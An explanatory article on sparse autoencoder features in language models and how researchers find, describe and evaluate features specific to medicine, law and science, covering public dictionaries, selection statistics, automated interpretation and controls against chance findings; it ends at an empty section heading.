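# Sparse autoencoder features for medicine, law and science in language models

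## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and when is it specific to a field?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal computations of a language model. For each word of a text, the language model computes a long list of numbers, which the autoencoder rewrites as a handful of active *features* out of many thousands. Some features are active mainly on medical text, others mainly on legal text or on chemistry. If such a feature tracked heart failure or the existence of a nondisclosure agreement, researchers could use it to check what the model represents about a patient or a contract without relying on what the model writes. But a feature that is active on medical text may track a diagnosis, a few words, or only the layout of a hospital note.

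### Activations and superposition

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which pass each vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, based partly on the surrounding tokens. The word "failure" starts as much the same vector in a cardiology note as in a report on a bankrupt company, but the vectors become different as the layers add to them. The running vector is called the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer is that token's *activation*. Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026).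 Most studies of features take their activations from the residual stream. It is the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024).

A single number in an activation (a "neuron") usually can't be interpreted on its own, because it tends to be high in several unrelated contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hypothesis about why, called *superposition*. On this hypothesis, a model represents more properties of text than its activation has numbers. Each property gets a direction, meaning a pattern across all the numbers, and the directions overlap. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further ones must interfere with the others. The interference does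 little harm as long as only a few properties are present at any one token.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) breaks the hypothesis into four assumptions: activations are sums of independent, interpretable parts; a part's direction identifies it and its length gives its strength; few parts are present at once; and there are more parts than dimensions. The paper also cites counterexamples. A sparse autoencoder will describe activations in these terms whether or not the assumptions hold for the property of interest.

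### From an activation to features and back

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the intuition behind the method: a large body of text touches on a great many concepts, but a single sentence contains very few of them. So the autoencoder has many features available and may use only a few at a time. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

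$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, and $f(x)$ holds one number for each feature, its activation strength on that token. The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are learned, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature in the model's activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is thus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss of the form

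$$\text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{penalty on active features})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error is worth trading for fewer active features. Nobody supplies labels, and nothing in the loss mentions meaning. For this reason Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself may represent. Most other papers use "feature" for the learned unit, which makes it easy to forget that the match between the two is a conjecture.

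Sparse autoencoders differ mainly in their activation function, $\sigma$. Cunningham and colleagues used ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and added a penalty on the sum of all strengths (the L1 penalty). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should be active. They instead use TopK, which keeps the *k* highest scores at each token and discards the rest, so the researcher sets the number of active features directly and needs no penalty. However, a feature can then drop out at a token just because *k* others scored higher, which is awkward if it is meant to detect heart failure. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes any score below it, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Its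 penalty counts the active features instead of summing their strengths.

A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that activations have three numbers and the dictionary has five features, and that the token "failure" in a hospital note has the activation (3.0, 5.0, 2.1). The encoder gives the five features raw scores of 5.0, 2.0, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.1. ReLU would keep the first three. TopK with *k* = 2 would keep the first two, and so would JumpReLU if every threshold stood at 0.5. Say that the feature scoring 5.0 is active throughout hospital notes and has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), while the one scoring 2.0 is active on mentions of heart failure and has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). With the constants at zero, the decoder returns

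$$5.0\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) + 2.0\,(0,\,0.6,\,0.8) = (3.0,\,5.2,\,1.6)$$

The squared error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. Adding the third feature, with direction (0, 0, 1) and strength 0.4, changes the reconstruction to (3.0, 5.2, 2.0) and reduces the error to 0.05, but makes the description longer.

### Measures of a dictionary's quality

The full set of features for one model and one layer is a *dictionary*, and its *width* is the number of features in it. Width can overstate how many features are in use, because some are "dead", meaning they never become active after training. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in a dictionary from the AI company Anthropic were active, while 7% of the features in their own largest dictionary, which had 16 million, were dead. *L0* is the average number of features active on a token.

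*Variance explained* is one minus the reconstruction error divided by a baseline error, and papers use different baselines. Gao and colleagues, like Lieberum and colleagues, use the error of always predicting the average activation. The paper by He and colleagues uses the squared length of the activation. In the example above, the squared length is 38.41, so the two-feature reconstruction scores 99.2%. If the average activation over all text were (2, 4, 1), the activation's squared distance from it would be 3.21, and the same reconstruction would score 91.0%. (Real figures average over many tokens.) Percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

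A different test inserts the reconstruction into the running model in place of the true activation and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. *Loss recovered* puts the damage on a scale from zero, for an activation replaced by zeros, to 100%, for no damage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zeros} - L_{reconstruction}}{L_{zeros} - L_{original}}$$

This scale can make a poor reconstruction look good because it compares it with wiping out the residual stream, which ruins the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss by this formula, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The dictionary therefore leaves out information that matters a good deal to the model's predictions, and this may include specialist knowledge.

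A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately even if its features mean nothing. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct them perfectly and have no useful structure.

### The public dictionaries

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues worked with models whose activations had 512 and 1,024 numbers. Anthropic published similar work that year on a one-layer model, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI moved to their commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Those models are closed, and training dictionaries for large models is expensive, so studies of medicine, law and science mostly rely on suites of dictionaries that other groups have trained on broad text and released for open models. Google produced two of these suites, one by Lieberum and colleagues and its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, by McDougall, Conmy and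 colleagues (2025). A suite by He and colleagues covers one Llama model, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table lists the residual-stream dictionaries in these suites; "2B" means two billion parameters.

| Suite | Released by | Models | Layers | Widths | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | All in 2B and 9B; three in 27B | 16K and 65K (2B), 16K and 131K (9B), 131K (27B); up to 1M at a few layers of 2B and 9B | JumpReLU |
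| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 | 32K, 128K | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All | 16K, 256K; also 64K and 1M at four layers | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | the Qwen Team | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B | All | 32K to 128K | TopK, *k* = 50 or 100 |

According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 also trains at several nested widths at once, so that the first part of the dictionary has to work on its own and has a place for broad features. For ordinary use, Google's download page for one of the Gemma 3 models, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, recommends a width of 64K or 256K and an L0 of 30 to 60.

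Most of these dictionaries are for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Gemma Scope 2 also includes dictionaries for assistant models, but in Qwen-Scope only the 27B dictionaries are for an assistant model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later added dictionaries for the Qwen3 assistant models at 1.7B and 4B, and for a few layers at 8B. A hospital or a law firm would use an assistant model, so a finding about a base model needs a further check before it is applied to the product.

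### Probes, directions and AUC

A feature is rarely the only way to read a property from an activation, and two simpler methods serve as baselines. A *linear probe* is a classifier that learns a weight for every number in the activation from labelled examples, such as notes with and without a diagnosis, and predicts the label from the weighted sum. A *difference-of-means direction* takes even less work to compute. It is the average activation of examples that have the property minus the average of those that lack it. Projecting a new activation onto that direction gives a score.

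*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) computes such directions for groups of diagnoses both from raw activations and from feature strengths, which the decoder converts back into a direction. Because the decoder is linear, the direction built from features equals the difference between the average reconstructions, so it differs from the raw-activation direction only by what the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

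Researchers compare these scores using the *AUC*, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen example with the property above a randomly chosen example without it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how common the property is, which is convenient for comparing rare categories but can mislead in practice, because most of the examples a feature flags may still be wrong. For example, if 10 notes in 1,000 concern heart failure, a feature with a respectable AUC might, at some threshold, catch 9 of them and wrongly flag a tenth of the rest. Only 9 of the 108 notes it flagged would then concern heart failure.

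A probe uses the whole activation, including whatever the dictionary drops, so its performance is a rough upper bound for single features. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' study, the probes reached an average AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 on ten of eleven models, and the best single features reached 0.80 to 0.92 on the Qwen models. Neither result shows that a model uses the information. Testing this requires an intervention such as *steering*, in which researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

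### Three things called a domain feature

A *domain feature* is active much more on one field's text than on other text. The definition is loose enough to cover three quite different findings.

The weakest kind of field-specific feature marks a type of text, such as court opinions or discharge summaries. Peng and colleagues mention an early example described as "citations in scientific papers". Showing that a feature does this requires testing it on documents that played no part in selecting it, and on texts of similar length and formality from outside the field. It also helps to separate style from subject by comparing a legal question in casual language with an unrelated matter written like a judgment. A plausible description is not enough to show this. One of the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list is labelled "legal terms and court case references", a description that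 a language model wrote after seeing examples. When the language model used that label to predict where the feature would be active, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with the feature's actual activity, compared with 0.55 for a feature described as marking the letter W.

A feature for heart failure has to meet a harder standard, because it must be distinguished from other medical topics. It should be active on heart failure and inactive on pneumonia, although both produce breathless patients and similar notes. It should also be active on a passage about a weak heart and fluid on the lungs that never uses the words "heart failure". A narrow feature can also be given too broad a name. Gao and colleagues describe a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" still earned a high score. The scoring method gave credit for covering the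 feature's active cases but deducted little for all the other uses of "stop". A "heart failure" feature that is active only on one stock phrase from discharge summaries could score well for the same reason.

The last possibility is that a feature matches a category that experts defined for their own purposes before anyone looked at the model. A researcher therefore cannot adjust the definition to suit the feature. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the seventeen chapters of a diagnostic coding system, such as diseases of the circulatory system, with codes that professional coders had assigned to real hospital notes. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) uses 26 "factors" from trade-secret law, which are recurring fact patterns that favour one side in a dispute. To support the claim that a feature matches such a category, a researcher needs reliable labels, unseen examples,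 and negatives from the neighbouring categories. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on other material. On the Qwen models, bare diagnosis names activated 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten, and notes from the adjacent chapter activated 0.3 to 0.6. Sentences about sport, food or geography activated almost none. The adjacent-chapter figure is the most informative, because a diagnosis name is far shorter than a note and might activate fewer features for that reason alone.

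Wording remains a problem even with expert categories. Zhang and Ashley's probes separated passages with and without each factor almost perfectly, at AUCs of 0.998 or more, but so did a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words. A high AUC can also come from a feature that is broader than the expert category. In Gemma-2 2B, feature 15378 is the best single indicator both that the information was available from public sources (AUC 0.934) and that the plaintiff disclosed it in a public forum (0.899), which are separate factors. In Qwen3-8B, feature 39452 is likewise the best single indicator of both. A feature that responds to information being public, however it became public, would produce this pattern. It would rank passages well for both factors but would not distinguish between them.

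## How are the features of a field found?

A new dictionary contains tens of thousands of numbered features without labels. To find the medical ones, a researcher can run texts through the model and look for features whose activity differs between medical and other text, or between labelled groups of medical texts. The researcher can also have a language model describe every feature and then search the descriptions.

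### Comparing how often features are active

The simplest procedure needs two unlabelled bodies of text, one from the field and one for reference. For each feature $j$, the researcher computes the share of tokens on which it is active in each:

$$p_{field}(j) = \frac{\text{field tokens with } f_j > 0}{\text{all field tokens}} \qquad p_{ref}(j) = \frac{\text{reference tokens with } f_j > 0}{\text{all reference tokens}}$$

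Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used these shares to look for features related to biological weapons, with Wikipedia text as the reference. They discarded every feature whose $p_{ref}$ exceeded a threshold, for example 0.01, ranked the rest by $p_{field}$ and kept the top ones. (They call the share a feature's "sparsity", so in their usage a feature with high sparsity is often active.)

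Here is an illustration with invented counts from 1,000 medical and 1,000 general tokens:

| Feature | Active on medical tokens | Active on general tokens | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 (12%) | 2 (0.2%) | 60 | 11.8 points |
| B | 400 (40%) | 380 (38%) | 1.05 | 2.0 points |

Ranking by frequency in medical text alone would put B first, although B may only mark common words. A maximum frequency of 1% in general text keeps A and discards B, as does requiring the ratio of medical to general frequency to be at least 10. If the difference between the two frequencies is used instead, a cut-off of 1 percentage point keeps both features and a cut-off of 5 points keeps only A.

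The ratio of 60 is imprecise because a count of 2 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000, so the ratio could be anywhere between 17 and 500. A feature active on one medical token and no general ones would have an infinite ratio. Requiring a minimum count helps. Counting documents as well as tokens also helps, because all 120 tokens could come from one long note.

Most of the procedure's failures come from the choice of reference text. Suppose that 5% of the reference is medical. A feature active on 30% of medical tokens and on nothing else would be active on 1.5% of the reference, so the 1% threshold would remove it. The threshold thus tends to remove the broadest features of any field that the reference covers well. The procedure can also keep features unrelated to the field when the two bodies of text differ in form. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed,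 Bonato and colleagues, 2025) compared biology research papers with Wikipedia text. A feature for the layout of research papers would pass such a comparison as easily as a feature for viruses.

Counting active tokens also ignores how strongly a feature is active. Farrell and colleagues examined a feature that responds to natural selection and adaptation. It reached a strength of 10.88 on biosecurity text but only 2.6 on general web text, where it was active on passages about survival and advantage. Muhamed and colleagues therefore score features by their average squared strength, so that one token at strength 10 counts as much as a hundred at strength 1. They keep the features whose ratio between the two corpora is in the top 5%, then rank those and take the highest. However, a 5% cut-off always keeps about 819 features from a dictionary of 16,384, regardless of how many features the field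 has.

### Ranking features by how well they separate labelled passages

With labelled passages, a researcher can look for something narrower than the field as a whole, such as one diagnosis or one type of contract clause. Zhang and Ashley average each feature's strength over the tokens of a passage, which gives the passage a score $s$ for that feature. They then compute the feature's AUC and rank all features by its distance from chance:

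$$\text{AUC}_j = P(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{+} = s_{-}) \qquad \text{rank by } |\text{AUC}_j - 0.5|$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the score of a random passage with the label and $s_{-}$ is the score of a random passage without it. Because distance counts in both directions, the ranking can select a feature that is *less* active when the label applies. Zhang and Ashley allow for this by fitting a small classifier to the top one or five features. The classifier learns whether high activity counts for or against the label.

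The second term of the formula matters a lot for sparse features because they score exactly zero on many passages. A feature that is active on 30% of heart-failure notes and on no other note has an AUC of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. A feature that is active on every hospital note, and usually somewhat stronger on those about heart failure, could easily reach 0.80. The second feature would rank higher, even though the first is never active on the wrong notes. A researcher who wants precise features should therefore also check what share of the passages that activate a feature have the label.

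Studies also differ in whether they average before or after encoding. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the model's activations over a whole hospital note and pass that average through the encoder, whereas Zhang and Ashley encode first and average the features' strengths. The results differ because the encoder sets low scores to zero. If a feature has a raw score of 5.0 on one token out of twenty, a score of zero on the others, and a threshold of 0.5, its average strength is 0.25. The averaged activation also gives a raw score of 0.25, but this is below the threshold, so the feature counts as inactive. Averaging first favours features that are active throughout a note over those that respond to one decisive phrase. It also gives the encoder an unusual input, since sparse autoencoders are trained on the activations of single tokens.

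### Subtracting group averages

The same labels can produce one direction instead of a list of features. This is the difference-of-means direction from the previous section, built from feature strengths. For a diagnostic chapter $C$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compute it as

$$v_C = W_{dec}\left(\bar{f}_{C} - \bar{f}_{\text{not } C}\right)$$

The bars mark average strengths over the notes inside and outside the chapter. This equation uses every feature, but elsewhere the paper describes first selecting features by AUC and then combining them. The two versions aren't equivalent, because leaving features out changes the direction.

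This procedure picks up every difference between the groups, including irrelevant ones. The toy dictionary from the previous section had one feature for hospital notes, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and one for heart failure, with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose their average strengths are 5.0 and 2.0 on heart-failure notes, and 1.0 and 0 on a mixed collection of texts. The decoded difference is

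$$4.0\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) + 2.0\,(0,\,0.6,\,0.8) = (2.4,\,4.4,\,1.6)$$

which points mostly towards "hospital note". If the comparison group consists of other hospital notes, with averages of 5.0 and 0, the hospital part cancels and leaves (0, 1.2, 1.6), the heart-failure direction alone. The choice of negatives therefore decides what the direction means.

Researchers also use differences in averages to choose individual features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares four ways of scoring features: by the difference in average strength, by the difference in how often they are active, by both together, and by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activity reveals about the model's behaviour. None was consistently best on the tasks tested, which were general ones such as changing sentiment and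 reducing toxic language. In one experiment, the researchers kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from roughly ranks 50 to 150, repeating this 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered Gemma-2 2B better than the original top 100. This suggests that small differences in rank are a poor guide to a feature's effect, although a few of the 32 sets would probably have done better by luck alone.

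Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to *feature splitting*, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features get high scores, while others with nearly the same direction rank far lower. If a dictionary splits heart failure into features for its symptoms, drugs and test results, the top five features may include only some of them.

### Searching and sorting descriptions

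A researcher without any texts can search existing feature descriptions for keywords. A feature counts as medical if its description contains a term from a list, such as "medical", "patient" or "disease". The main public source of descriptions is Neuronpedia, a website that displays features of many public dictionaries with example texts. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes Neuronpedia's descriptions by default, but stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can also write them.

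Searching feature descriptions with a short list of terms misses many relevant features. Peng and colleagues reprint descriptions that include "Meningitis symptoms", "Visual deficits" and "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia". A search for "medical" would miss the first two, and a search for "chemistry" would miss the third. Longer lists create false matches. Another of their examples, "Drugs or drug-related topics", could concern medicines or narcotics. The word "discharge" could refer to a patient, a battery or a debt.

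A language model can handle synonyms and ambiguous words better. The researcher gives it each feature's description with a list of fields and asks for the best fit, or for "none". This needs no labelled texts, but the results depend on how the prompt defines the fields and on whether the model may choose more than one. Toxicology, for example, could count as medicine, chemistry or law. Small error rates also matter when the dictionary is large. Suppose that 1% of 65,536 features are medical, and that the model recognises all 655 of them but also labels 2% of the others as medical. That would add about 1,300 false ones, so about two-thirds of the features labelled medical would be wrong.

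Neither method can correct a bad description. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose diagnosis codes over generated descriptions partly to avoid this source of error. But with labels, researchers can find only features for categories they already had in mind, while a list of descriptions may include features that nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues consider this kind of discovery the best use of sparse autoencoders.

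### How a language model describes a feature and tests the description

A dictionary has too many features for people to inspect, so researchers use *automated interpretation*. A language model writes a description of each feature, and a second step tests whether the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used version of this method.

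The researchers first run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they then show 40 snippets of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, and ask it what the snippets have in common. The tokens where the feature is active are highlighted, and their activation strengths are listed. The researchers estimate the cost at about $200 per million features.

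The description depends on which snippets the model is shown. Snippets taken only from the feature's strongest activations tend to produce a concise, specific description that leaves out the weaker cases. Paulo and colleagues found that taking snippets evenly from ten levels of activation strength could instead produce descriptions too broad to be informative. If a feature's strongest examples are about heart failure and its weaker ones are about kidney disease and fatigue, the model might describe it too narrowly as "heart failure" or too broadly as "health problems".

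Specialist features pose two further difficulties. A feature may be so rare in general text that few examples of it can be found. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features, 15% were never active on the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active at most 200 times. These figures fell to 1% and 15% on text closer to the dictionary's training data. Many of these features were therefore rarely or never active because the first sample had too little text on their subjects. A feature may also depend on more than 32 tokens of context, such as a diagnosis at the top of a long note. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to describe such features poorly.

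The most common test is *detection*, in which a language model receives the description and a mixture of new passages and decides which of them activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. In *simulation*, an older test, the model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Paulo and colleagues recommend using detection and fuzzing together. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

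### Why a good score can go with a bad description

*SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of detection that uses 14 passages for each feature. Two are among the feature's strongest examples, two are sampled with a weighting towards strong activity, and ten are random web text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that the score is the share of the 14 that the language model classifies correctly. If the feature is inactive on all ten random passages, a model that always answers "none" scores 10 out of 14, or 71%.

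Suppose a feature responds only to heart failure but is described as "medical text". Random web passages are rarely medical, so the language model would pick out the four active passages and get all 14 right. If the ten random passages were instead notes about pneumonia, the model would flag all 14 passages and get only 4 right, or 29%. A high score on random text therefore doesn't show whether a feature responds to one disease or to medicine in general.

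The description of the "stop" feature in the previous section was also too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the test cannot catch an overly broad description if the collection never shows the word in other contexts. In an informal check, language models turned some of the generated descriptions into text-matching rules. About half the rules matched the features' activity almost perfectly, and the rest flagged too much text to varying degrees.

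A description can fit each of two features well without explaining how they differ. *DECODE* (2026) describes features that each respond to an arbitrary part of mathematical vocabulary. "Mathematical terms" would be an acceptable description of any of them, but it wouldn't explain why one feature is active on a given term and another isn't. A researcher who counted these features as distinct mathematical concepts might be attributing structure to the dictionary that it doesn't have.

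The way a test is constructed can also inflate scores. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The active examples were 17-token snippets cropped around the feature's strongest token, so their ninth token was nearly always marked. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without reading the description, gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples) of 0.979. The language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. When the marks on the inactive examples were placed at random, the shortcut's score fell to 0.880, and its lead over the language models was no longer statistically clear.

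In the few cases where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it. Chen's result therefore shows that a fuzzing score needs a baseline, but not that the stored descriptions are bad. One baseline gives each feature another feature's description. On ordinary text without centred snippets, one scoring model's simulation score, averaged over 49 features, was 0.331 with the true descriptions and 0.013 with swapped ones. For medical features, swapping descriptions only among medical features would be a harder test. Detection avoids the shortcut because it uses no marks.

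Researchers can also make the test harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes descriptions from one set of articles and tests them on another, with examples from every quarter of a feature's range of activation strength. Besides random inactive passages, its test includes passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For a heart-failure feature, these might well be passages about other heart conditions. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) discusses another approach, in which a language model writes new text from the description and researchers check whether the feature becomes active. This exposes descriptions that are too broad. If a feature described as "heart failure" is inactive on most new passages about heart failure, it tracks something narrower.

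*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues for evaluating features without written descriptions, because choices made in writing them affect the score. In one of its tests, a judge sees several texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. This measures whether the feature's texts have something recognisable in common, but not whether that something is medical.

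All these methods describe a feature by the text that activates it, but some features are easier to understand by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those passages share no simple pattern. A search for passages *about* a subject could miss such a feature.

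### Why the best of 65,000 features looks better than it is

Suppose that none of a dictionary's 65,536 features has anything to do with medicine, and that each is active on 1 in 1,000 tokens of any text. In a sample of 1,000 medical and 1,000 general tokens, each feature has about a 0.13% chance of being active on at least five medical tokens and no general ones. About 88 features would therefore meet this condition by chance, and each would have an infinite ratio of medical to general activations.

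The same thing happens with the AUC. For a feature unrelated to the label, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_{+} + n_{-} + 1}{12\,n_{+}\,n_{-}}}$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of passages with and without the label. With 50 of each, this is 0.058. The best of 65,536 such features should be about 4.3 standard deviations above the middle, at an AUC of 0.75, and on new passages it would fall back to 0.5. Searching all 36 layers of a model like Qwen3-8B increases the number of candidates to 2.4 million and the best AUC to about 0.79. With 500 passages of each kind and one layer, it would be only 0.58. (These figures treat the features as independent and ignore tied scores, so they somewhat overstate the effect.)

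Choosing features on one set of passages and reporting their scores on another avoids this problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this by splitting their hospital notes in half. For the best features in Qwen3-8B, the AUC was 0.886 on the half used for choosing and 0.881 on the other. The gap is small because features this good easily outrank irrelevant ones that score well by chance. But each figure covers seventeen diagnostic chapters, and the gap could be larger in some of them. The smallest chapter has 78 notes, or about 39 in each half, and by the formula above the best of 65,536 irrelevant features would reach an AUC of about 0.70 on those 39.

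The two sets must also be independent. Notes about one patient share a history and often whole paragraphs, so a feature chosen on some of them could do well on the rest by responding to details specific to that patient. Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept all of each patient's notes in the same half of the data, and the AUC on the held-out half was 0.877. The layer should also be chosen without using the test set. Zhang and Ashley selected features on training passages but then reported the layer with the highest AUC on the test passages. This probably inflated the AUC only slightly, since they compared just three layers and the best typically beat the next by 0.011. The inflation could be larger with dozens of layers and fewer passages.

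### Controls for wording, length and luck

*Shuffled labels* show how good a result the search can produce by chance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues assigned the chapter labels to notes at random, repeated the whole search, and used the resulting directions as a comparison for steering. Repeating the whole search is important because shuffling the labels only after choosing the features would give an AUC near 0.5 and hide the advantage of choosing among thousands of features.

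Comparing the selected features with *random features* tests whether almost any part of the dictionary would work. Zhang and Ashley drew random sets of five features twenty times and got average AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58. This baseline is easy to beat because most features are inactive on any short passage. In the Qwen dictionaries they used, only 100 features are active on a token. A fairer comparison would draw from features that are about as active on legal text as the selected ones.

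Neither control detects a feature that responds only to wording. To check for this, researchers train a *word-count classifier* on the same passages. Zhang and Ashley's did about as well as their probes, so high AUCs on those passages don't show that the features track more than words. A better test uses passages in which the words stay the same but the facts change. Zhang and Ashley suggest passages where someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures. A feature for the plaintiff's precautions should be inactive on these, while one for words like "password" and "locked" would remain active.

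Tests also need to control for passage length. A feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens will be active at least once in 39% of 50-token passages and 99% of 500-token passages. If the passages with a label are longer than those without it, the feature will seem to detect the label. Averaging over tokens reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because a short passage is still more likely to score exactly zero. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that some of their positive and negative passages differ in length, and recommend matching the lengths in future tests.

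## Does a field need a dictionary trained on its own texts?

The search methods described above can find only features that a dictionary already has. Most public dictionaries were trained on broad text, where a rare disease or a narrow legal doctrine hardly ever appears. Some researchers therefore train dictionaries on text from a single field, or use such text to extend a general-purpose dictionary.

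### Why rare concepts may lack features

The argument for training a dictionary on a field's own texts is that a dictionary has a fixed number of features, and training favours those that lower the average loss most. A feature's contribution is roughly the share of tokens on which it is active, multiplied by the error it removes each time. Suppose a feature for dates is active on 1 in 1,000 web tokens and removes 2 units of squared error each time, an average of 0.002 per token. A feature for cardiac amyloidosis, a rare heart disease, might remove 20 units but be active on only 1 token in a million, an average of 0.00002. The date feature contributes a hundred times more, so the dictionary learns dates. In a cardiology collection that mentions amyloidosis on 1 token in 5,000, the disease feature would contribute 0.004, more than the date feature's 0.002.

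The best evidence that frequency matters this much comes from Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had features of their own, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase containing it and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude described those features, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below

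$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold for a concept to have a feature was around one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. If the rule also held for a dictionary of 16,384 features, far smaller than any tested, the threshold would be about one mention in 16,000 tokens. Most diseases are probably mentioned less often than that on the web.

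Small public dictionaries seem to lack features for some subjects. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether feature activity could reveal correlations planted in a collection of documents. A Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 features recovered none of them, probably because it often had no feature for the planted subject. A wider dictionary helped more than a larger language model.

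Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on much the same mixture of text as the model, so their result doesn't show whether a concept lacks a feature because it was rare in the dictionary's training data or in the model's. More text from the field should help if the concept was rare in the dictionary's data, but no dictionary can recover a concept that was too rare in the model's data for the model to represent it clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives other possible reasons for a failed search, including the encoder, the choice of activations and the constraints on the dictionary.

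Information can also be present when a dictionary has no single feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary can represent a concept by combining broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A dictionary without an amyloidosis feature might combine features for heart failure and protein deposits. This would preserve the information but give a researcher no single feature to monitor.

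### A dictionary trained on medical exam questions

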